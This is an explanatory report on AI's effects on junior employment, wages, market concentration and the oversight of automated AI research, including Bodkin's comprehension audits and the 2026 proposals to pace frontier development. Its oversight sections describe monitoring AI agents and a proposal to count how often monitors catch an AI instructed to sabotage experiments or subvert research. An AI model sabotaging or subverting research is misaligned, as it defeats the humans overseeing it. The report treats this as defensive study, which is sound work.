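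They don't claim that AI caused the gap. Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways, and their relative employment was already changing before ChatGPT. It rose by about 13 percentage points early in the pandemic and then fell by about 30. About 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise, and the other 17 need another explanation.

Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the estimated gap between the most and least exposed groups, from 18 points to 9. Adding controls for interest rates and remote work reduces it to 8 points, which is no longer statistically significant. The smaller estimate weakens the case that AI caused the gap if the pandemic damaged graduates' skills, because the education control then removes a distortion. But if AI replaces the knowledge that universities teach, the control removes part of AI's effect.

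The gap is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and 13.2 points at ADP's clients. The two sources show similar gaps, 21 and 23 points, for professional, information and financial services, where most machine-learning engineers and credit analysts work. They differ mainly on education, health and public administration.

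None of this evidence measures automated machine-learning research. The exposure ratings cover every use of a language model, from writing emails to answering customers. The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computer occupations, so agents that do the work of machine-learning engineers can't be the main cause.

### Remote work as a rival explanation

Occupations that can use language models are largely the ones that people can do from home. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) put the rank correlation between exposure to language models and exposure to remote work at 0.77. They argue that remote work makes junior staff less attractive to hire, because supervising them takes more of a senior colleague's time and they learn more slowly.

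To separate the explanations, they used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. Their method, difference-in-differences, compares how hiring changed after 2022 in more and less exposed occupations. It assumes hiring in both would otherwise have changed in the same way. The table shows the percentage-point change in juniors' share of new hires for each standard deviation of exposure.

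| Exposure | Estimated alone | Estimated together |
|---|---|---|
| Remote work | −1.88 | −1.57 |
| Generative AI | −1.59 | −0.45 |

AI and remote work each look like a convincing explanation for lower junior hiring when considered alone, but most of the AI effect disappears when the model includes both. Firms that advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 also later hired fewer juniors than firms with a similar mix of occupations.

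The timing may also favour remote work as an explanation. Deming (2026), in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, notes that juniors' share of hires was already about 5 points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT appeared. However, the share had also dipped in 2020 and 2021, and Lambert and Schindler themselves date the sharp break to late 2022.

Remote work doesn't explain everything in the ADP data. Bank tellers, receptionists and file clerks can't easily work from home but are highly exposed to AI, and young workers' employment also grew more slowly in exposed jobs like these. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the remote-work analysis as closely as they could on payroll data, AI exposure still predicted a fall in juniors' share of hires. They measure seniority by age, while the remote-work study uses job title and work history. The data on hires and advertisements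 also end in 2025, while the gap in the payroll data was still widening in 2026.

### Unemployment among recent graduates

A fall in hiring for some jobs need not raise graduate unemployment, because graduates may find other jobs. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at unemployment directly. They compared data from the US government's monthly household survey for June to August 2026 with data from the previous four summers, because new graduates' unemployment always rises when they leave university.

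The unemployment rate for US college graduates aged 22 to 25 was 7.3%, between a low of 6.3% in 2022 and a high of 7.8% in 2024, according to Infobae's *El desempleo de los graduados universitarios en EE. UU. no empeora* (2026). It did not rise significantly compared with the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one raised the rate by nearly two percentage points but did not change the conclusion. Fairlie and Wu also found some evidence that unemployment was higher in occupations suited to remote work. Unemployment in AI-exposed occupations moved in the direction expected if AI were doing harm, but the change was not statistically significant, according to TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect*.

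These results are compatible with the payroll study. At ADP's clients, growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the losses, so total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 1.9%. If a graduate who wanted to be a programmer works in a shop instead, the household survey still counts them as employed, even though programming employment in the payroll data is lower. The survey is also too small to detect modest changes within single occupations.

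European evidence is just as divided. In Germany, full-time employment of 20- to 24-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI has fallen by 14% since the third quarter of 2022, from about 279,000 to 239,000, according to Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026). In France, permanent hires of people in their twenties fell by 28.3% in the most exposed occupations and 7.5% in the least exposed, according to Bertheau's *Après ChatGPT, moins d'embauches pour les juniors, quels risques pour l'avenir ?* (2026). But Eurofound, an EU agency, found no disproportionate effect on the young across the 27 member states. The share of newly hired young people in occupations with high AI use rose from 27.7% in 2019 to 30.3% in 2025.

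### How automation can raise or lower wages

Automation displaces workers from some tasks, which lowers labour's share of income. It also makes output cheaper, which raises demand for the tasks that people still do. The average wage is

wage = labour's share of income × output per worker

Automation is worse for wages when machines are only slightly cheaper than the workers they replace. Suppose labour's share of income is 60% and machines take over a twentieth of workers' tasks, reducing that share to 57%. If the machines do those tasks 15% more cheaply than people did, output rises by only about 0.5% and the average wage falls by about 4.5%. If they do them 90% more cheaply, output rises by about 7% and the average wage rises by about 2%.

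A simple model shows what happens as automation approaches completion. Production consists of many complementary tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Machines can do a share α of the tasks and only people can do the rest. There are K machines per worker, each as productive as a person at the tasks it can do. As long as people do only the tasks that machines can't, output per worker (Y) and the wage (w) are

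Y = 1 / [α²/K + (1 − α)²]

w = [(1 − α)Y]²

With ten machines per worker, the model gives these results.

| Tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

The wage rises at first because cheap machine work makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, then falls because workers crowd into fewer tasks. Once machines can do about 91% of the tasks, people start competing with them for the same work and are paid only what it costs to use a machine. Output is 11 times as high as at the start, but most of the income goes to the machines' owners.

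Now suppose that automation stops at 90%, because the remaining tasks need a human being, and that machines keep multiplying.

| Machines per worker | Wage if people keep 10% of tasks | Wage if machines can do everything |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 100 | 31 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 86 | 1 |
| Unlimited | 100 | 1 |

In this second model, human work becomes the scarce input and workers end up with nearly all the income. The two models differ in whether they assume that some essential tasks will remain that only people can do. The tasks must be essential because work that only people can do won't support high wages if customers can easily do without it.

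If automation and the number of machines both grow, the wage depends on which grows faster. The wage peaks when people's share of the tasks has fallen to 1/√(1 + K), where K is the number of machines per worker. This share is 30% with ten machines per worker and about 3% with 1,000. Wages could therefore rise for many years before falling, and we could not tell from the rise which of the two models is right.

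Both versions treat workers as interchangeable. A displaced credit analyst may be unable to do the remaining tasks, so their wage can fall while the average wage rises.

So far, AI has had little effect on base pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in pay trends between occupations more and less exposed to AI, although their data exclude bonuses and shares. Temple University (2026) reports that the economist Joshua Mask found lower pay among new workers in occupations suited to remote work, but no consistent effect of AI exposure.

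### Why speed matters

An occupation can shrink without layoffs if it shrinks no faster than people leave it. Suppose it has 100 workers, 10 of whom retire or change career each year, and employers eventually want 80. They can reach 80 over four years by hiring about five people a year instead of ten. If they make the change in one year, they hire nobody and lay off ten people. Laid-off workers often lose the higher pay they had built up over years in one job, so the cost per lost job is likely to be higher when employers cut jobs faster.

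Even the slow version halves the number of openings for newcomers, which is roughly the pattern at ADP's clients. It may also cause a shortage of experienced people later. Agents increase the need for such people to review their work, and most reviewers usually learned the job as juniors.

The usual precedent for rapid disruption is the "China shock", the surge of Chinese imports after the late 1990s. In 2016, the economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues estimated that it had reduced US employment by 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011. Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson later found that employment in the worst-hit areas was still depressed in 2019, long after import growth had levelled off.

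The China shock eliminated at most about 200,000 jobs a year in a workforce of well over 100 million. The losses lasted mainly because they were concentrated in particular factory towns, where shops and services declined too and many people didn't move away. The China shock is therefore better evidence about the effects of geographically concentrated job losses than about the effects of rapid ones.

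The decline in young workers' jobs is less geographically concentrated than the loss of factory jobs to Chinese competition. Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations has fallen by about 21% in the West, 13% in the Northeast, 9% in the Midwest and 7% in the South. Young people also tend to move and retrain more easily than factory workers in mid-career. But the comparison could be too optimistic, because workers who lost factory jobs could in principle move to industries that didn't compete with China, whereas fast and broad automation could shrink many occupations at once and leave workers fewer jobs to move to.

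### Advantages of large operators

Large companies gain more from the same percentage improvement. A 0.05% increase in advertising revenue is worth about $98 million a year to Meta and $5,000 to a company with $10 million in revenue. Meta's search cost $720,000 in computing for a single search model. A 0.05% gain would repay that cost within a year only for companies with revenue above $1.44 billion, even if all the extra revenue were profit.

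Large companies can also detect smaller improvements. By the rule of thumb used earlier, the smallest effect that a live test can reliably detect is 4σ/√n, where σ is the metric's standard deviation and n is the number of users in each group. The table assumes a metric whose standard deviation equals its average.

| Users in each group | Smallest detectable change |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1.8% |
| 5 million | 0.18% |
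| 500 million | 0.018% |

The agents' successful changes at YouTube raised the site-wide metric by 0.03% to 0.08%. A site with 10 million users could copy such changes, but it could only test many of them together, so it could not tell which ones worked.

Evidence is an even greater barrier in driving. A newcomer with 500 cars, each covering 50,000 miles a year, would need 11 years to drive the 275 million miles without a death needed to show that its cars match the human record. Regulators and customers could lower that barrier by accepting evidence from simulators or from less serious crashes. Validation agents likewise pay off mainly for large banks.

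### Lower costs for entrants

Small companies benefit most when they can measure success offline. With tools like the $10 search-space agent and Google's pretrained tabular model, a small lender may no longer need a specialist to tune its models. Better models also become cheap quickly. If the price of reaching a given score with open models keeps falling 3.2-fold a year, a task that costs $10,000 today will cost about $300 in three years.

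There are some signs that more new companies are entering the market. Applications to start new US businesses are well above their pre-pandemic level, and early research suggests that companies built around AI are leaner and employ more senior and more technical staff, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues note. This comparison with pre-pandemic years doesn't show that AI caused the increase. Growth in new businesses could also distort the payroll results, because ADP's sample contains few very small firms and would miss young people who moved to them.

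Research agents make it cheaper to build a competent credit model or video ranker, but they don't supply the borrowers' repayment histories or millions of viewers that large operators already have. Concentration is therefore more likely to increase in markets where improving a product depends on data from a company's own users, such as social media, than in markets where companies can buy the data they need. This prediction is based on costs, and testing it would require market shares from before and after companies adopted research agents.

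### How the gains divide

Who benefits depends partly on how much competition an agent's developer faces. Suppose a new agent would save the lender in the earlier example $1.2 million a year on $1 billion of loans. If a free open model would save it $1 million a year, the agent's developer can charge at most $200,000 a year. If no alternative existed, the developer could charge almost the full $1.2 million.

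A lender can keep the saving as profit if it alone has the better model, but if all its rivals have it too, competition will push them to pass the saving on. Borrowers will then pay up to 0.12 percentage points less in interest, though not all will benefit equally, as the mortgage study described earlier showed.

The available evidence shows only part of how the gains from automated research are divided. AI companies' revenue has been growing about threefold a year, so developers receive some of the gains, but they spend much of the money on computing. GPU time was the main cost for most agents in METR's speedrun test, which suggests that the owners of chips and data centres collect more from automated research than the sellers of language models do. Some companies are on every side of these transactions. Google, for example, develops the Gemini models, runs data centres and owns YouTube.

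Most firms that deploy the technology have yet to see a gain, judging by the survey of executives described earlier. Consumers seem to benefit from chatbots, which they value at more than the companies earn from them. Free services such as YouTube and Facebook can't get cheaper, so their users benefit only if the recommendations get better, and the platforms' published results don't establish that they do.

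## Public oversight of systems that improve quickly

Suppose a team of reviewers can check 40 changes a week and agents submit 50. After a year the backlog is 520 changes, or 13 weeks of work. Delays start even before the reviewers reach full capacity, because submissions arrive unevenly. In the simplest queueing model, the average time from submission to decision is

wait = 1 / (μ − λ)

If reviewers can check 40 changes per week, the wait is a quarter of a working day when 20 changes arrive each week, just over a day when 36 arrive, and a full week when 39 arrive.

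A company that can't hire more reviewers or slow its agents has to check faster, check fewer changes or check less thoroughly. Code review in open-source AI projects seems to have become less thorough. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) analysed code changes at 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code from a typical regular contributor rose by 183%. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate for changes with traces of AI use, and to 46% for other changes.

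Multiplying these figures suggests that reviewers wrote 1.0 to 1.3 times as many comments as before, on nearly three times as much code. The estimate is rough because it combines a median with a pooled average. Comments are also an imperfect measure of attention, because automated tools may now catch small errors that reviewers used to point out.

### Ways to shorten the queue

With pre-approval, a reviewer checks every change before it takes effect. This gives the most protection if the checks are thorough, but a long queue pressures reviewers to approve changes they don't understand. Checking changes one at a time can also miss harm that several changes cause together.

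Risk-based sampling concentrates on the changes that seem most dangerous, so it depends on auditors recognising dangerous changes in advance. If auditors instead check a random 5% of changes, they have a 95% chance of missing a single dangerous one. Random sampling is better at detecting recurring problems. If a fifth of a team's changes have a serious flaw that auditors would notice, checking 20 random changes gives them about a 99% chance of finding at least one.

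Bodkin and colleagues propose that auditors sample people's understanding as well as their code. In a "comprehension audit", the staff responsible for a piece of research would explain its design, code and results to independent auditors without help from AI. They wouldn't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since often nobody can. If they failed, the company would have to hold back any release that depends on the work until they could explain it, and repeated failures would lead to rollbacks. Bodkin and colleagues know of no AI company whose published rules make human understanding a condition for continuing.

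A company can release a change to 1% of users first and reverse it if something goes wrong. This works for a video ranker, but not where harm appears late, as with loan defaults, or is permanent. The effects of a flaw in training code can also remain in the trained model after engineers correct the code, and removing them means training the model again.

Automated checking is the only one of these methods that can easily keep up with agents. But if agents submit ten times as many changes, a checker that catches 90% of faults lets through as many as got through before with no checker. A checker built on the same language model as the agents may also miss the same faults they do. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests testing for this by instructing an AI system to sabotage experiments in a sandbox and counting how often the company's monitoring catches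 the sabotage.

### The Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, these platforms must assess their "systemic risks", such as harm to minors, public health or elections, at least once a year and before they deploy any functionality likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The assessment must cover recommender systems. Platforms must then reduce the risks they find and pay for an independent audit each year. The European Commission can fine platforms that break these rules up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

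The platform assesses the risks itself and doesn't need the Commission's approval before launching. In 2024, TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos. The Commission opened proceedings because TikTok had not assessed the risks beforehand, and TikTok agreed to withdraw the rewards programme permanently.

The Commission has also applied the Act to recommenders. In January 2026 it extended an investigation of X to cover its switch to a recommender based on the language model Grok. In February it preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive and broke the Act, citing its highly personalised recommender and features such as infinite scroll. The finding is not final, and TikTok can contest it.

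An agent that makes a hundred changes to a recommender, each worth 0.05%, may never make one that counts as critical, even if together they alter what people watch as much as replacing the whole recommender would. Only the annual assessment would then cover the combined effect, and only if the platform measured it, for example by keeping a group of users on the old system.

### Lenders that err together

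Bank supervisors mostly examine one bank's model at a time, which can miss errors that many banks share. Suppose ten lenders of equal size each forecast their default rate with a typical error σ of one percentage point, and the errors have a correlation of ρ. The typical error for the ten lenders together is

combined error = σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/10)

If the errors are independent, they largely cancel out, and the combined error is 0.3 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the combined error is 0.9 points. Each model could pass its own validation in either case.

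Automated research could increase the correlation between lenders' models if lenders use agents built on the same few language models, since those agents may all try the same familiar techniques. It could also reduce the correlation by making it cheap for each lender to build its own model instead of buying a common one.

In November 2024, the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the financial system for the G20 countries, named market correlations and dependence on a few suppliers among the main risks of AI. In October 2025 it reported that authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring these risks and lacked good data. Some data comes from the UK survey of financial firms mentioned earlier, in which the three most common outside suppliers of AI models accounted for 44% of all those named. This shows that firms share suppliers, but not whether their models make the same mistakes.

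The best-known case of similar models failing together comes from trading. In August 2007, several hedge funds with similar quantitative strategies lost heavily within days, probably because one or more of them sold quickly and pushed down the prices of shares that the others also held. Loans don't trade as quickly as shares, so the case is weak evidence of how fast lenders' losses would spread. Little evidence exists on whether machine-learning credit models fail together. Supervisors could collect it by running several lenders' models on the same past applications and measuring how often the models make the same errors.

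### What AI laboratories disclose

Chan and colleagues focus mainly on the "oversight gap", the difference between how much checking AI research needs and how much it gets. They propose 14 metrics, grouped here by subject.

| Subject | Proposed metrics | Published so far |
|---|---|---|
| Research ability | Scores on research tasks; comparisons of people, AI and mixed teams; yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score | Many benchmark scores, but little about training compute since 2024 |
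| Amount of automation | Staff surveys; researchers' use of time; headcount and performance; uses of compute; compute's share of research spending | Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures on delegated work, but few details of compute or spending |
| Quality of oversight | Share of planned sabotage that monitoring catches; defects in AI's work, by level of review; AI's part in major decisions; actions AI may take without approval | OpenAI's rate of human intervention and Anthropic's figures on monitoring its agents |
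| Need for oversight | Tests for behaviour such as cheating or sabotage; attempts by AI to subvert real research | Test results for new models and accounts of individual incidents |

Oversight is the least-covered subject. According to Bodkin and colleagues, no leading laboratory publishes a measure of how well its staff understand the agents' work. OpenAI's intervention rate comes closest, but an engineer can send work back without reading the code if a test failed.

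Some of the metrics would be easy to collect, because companies already know their headcount and compute spending. Counting the defects that escaped review is much harder, because someone has to find them first. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for sensitive figures, such as how often AI systems try to subvert research, and perhaps publish only industry totals.

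Cunningham and colleagues want data that would show whether AI research is close to sustaining its own acceleration. They ask laboratories for the following:

- the training compute of models released since 2024, which would show how fast algorithms are improving;
- research spending each year, divided between staff, data, experiments and running AI;
- the share of technical advances that AI produces;
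- experiments on how much more productive researchers become with a better model.

The share of OpenAI's research compute used for internal coding rose 100-fold, but the size of that share can't be calculated from the increase alone. By one earlier estimate, running AI would need to take up about half of a laboratory's research budget for acceleration to occur. A laboratory that spent only 5% of its research budget this way would probably still be well below that threshold.

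METR credits the laboratories with releasing a lot of useful data during 2026. But Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said what value of its automation metrics would make it slow down. Choosing such a value is difficult. In a survey they cite, 14 of 25 AI researchers ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk, but some doubted that anyone could define a useful limit. One objected that more concrete limits have less to do with the danger of runaway improvement.

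### Proposals to pace automated research

Cunningham and colleagues warn that regulators, courts and legislatures may fall behind if AI progress accelerates. In *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues define "pacing the frontier" as deliberately slowing the arrival of AI systems above a given level of capability. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for such a slowdown. The signatories said that these tools didn't yet exist and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone.

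On 30 November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a law requiring a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help build later ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic already applies a 14-day wait to new models that advance the frontier, with an exemption for safety research.

The effect depends on how long each generation of models takes. The table adds the wait to the length of each generation and assumes, as in the earlier example, that the effect of an improvement grows by 20% per generation.

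| Waiting period | Yearly growth if a generation takes six months | Yearly growth if a generation takes one month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.44-fold | 8.9-fold |
| 14 days | 1.40-fold | 4.5-fold |
| 60 days | 1.32-fold | 2.1-fold |
| 90 days | 1.28-fold | 1.7-fold |

A waiting period slows progress only slightly while model generations are long, but sharply if they become short, which is when people would have the least time to react. The real effect would be weaker than in the table, because a laboratory could keep using its older models during the wait and could describe some of its ordinary research as safety work.

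OpenAI prefers to limit capability directly. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed on 22 November that companies agree not to build models beyond a common limit until researchers can understand and monitor them better, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. The limit would depend partly on perplexity, the measure of prediction error mentioned earlier:

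perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to each word fragment that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely fragments. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman supported limits that would rise as safeguards improve, but gave no figure for the limits and did not say who would enforce them.

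Perplexity is easy to measure, but it depends on the test text and on how the software divides that text into tokens. Companies would need a common text that none of them had trained on. Tools, reinforcement learning or more time to reason can make a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. OpenAI would use other evaluations alongside it, according to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*.

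As of early December 2026, these limits are still voluntary. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, though smaller-scale research continues. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September for safety and security work.

Amodei argues that only a law will make every company comply. He also wants risk assessments before companies train a model or use it internally, tests by government agencies or licensed organisations, and a regulator that can block dangerous releases. President Trump opposes broad restrictions on AI development, and The Straits Times reports that the Democrats' gains in the November elections make a dispute with Congress likely.

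### The case against pacing

Slower progress delays the benefits of better models. If AI raises productivity by about 0.5% a year, as the executives surveyed expect, a three-month delay would leave output about 0.1% lower than it would otherwise have been. The loss would be far larger if the next models could speed up the search for new medicines. It might be smaller in the short run, because companies could go on adopting the models they already have.

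Another country might also overtake the one that slows down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese laboratories six to seven months behind American ones. If a 90-day wait lengthened each American generation from six months to nine while China kept its pace, China would gain about three months per generation and close the gap in roughly a year and a half.

ChinaTalk estimates that American laboratories would lead Chinese ones by 13 to 14 months if the Chinese laboratories couldn't learn from American models, methods and research. Chinese laboratories would therefore slow down too if there were fewer American advances to copy. On that view, the United States could slow its own companies for a while without losing its lead.

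Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks a short slowdown isn't enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate that agreement. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because of AI's benefits and the danger that authoritarian states would build it first.

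Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei's plan has no protection against officials who misuse the power to stop AI development. He adds that rules only companies with many lawyers can follow would protect the largest laboratories from competition.

Compliance with any of these proposals would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use, but neither shows whether a new model is helping to design its successor. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't tell whether its rivals follow comparable standards. Amodei proposes giving independent assessors the same access inside each company as its employees have, so they could see which models its researchers use. That could work for companies under American law, but China would have to agree to something similar before either country could check the other's laboratories.
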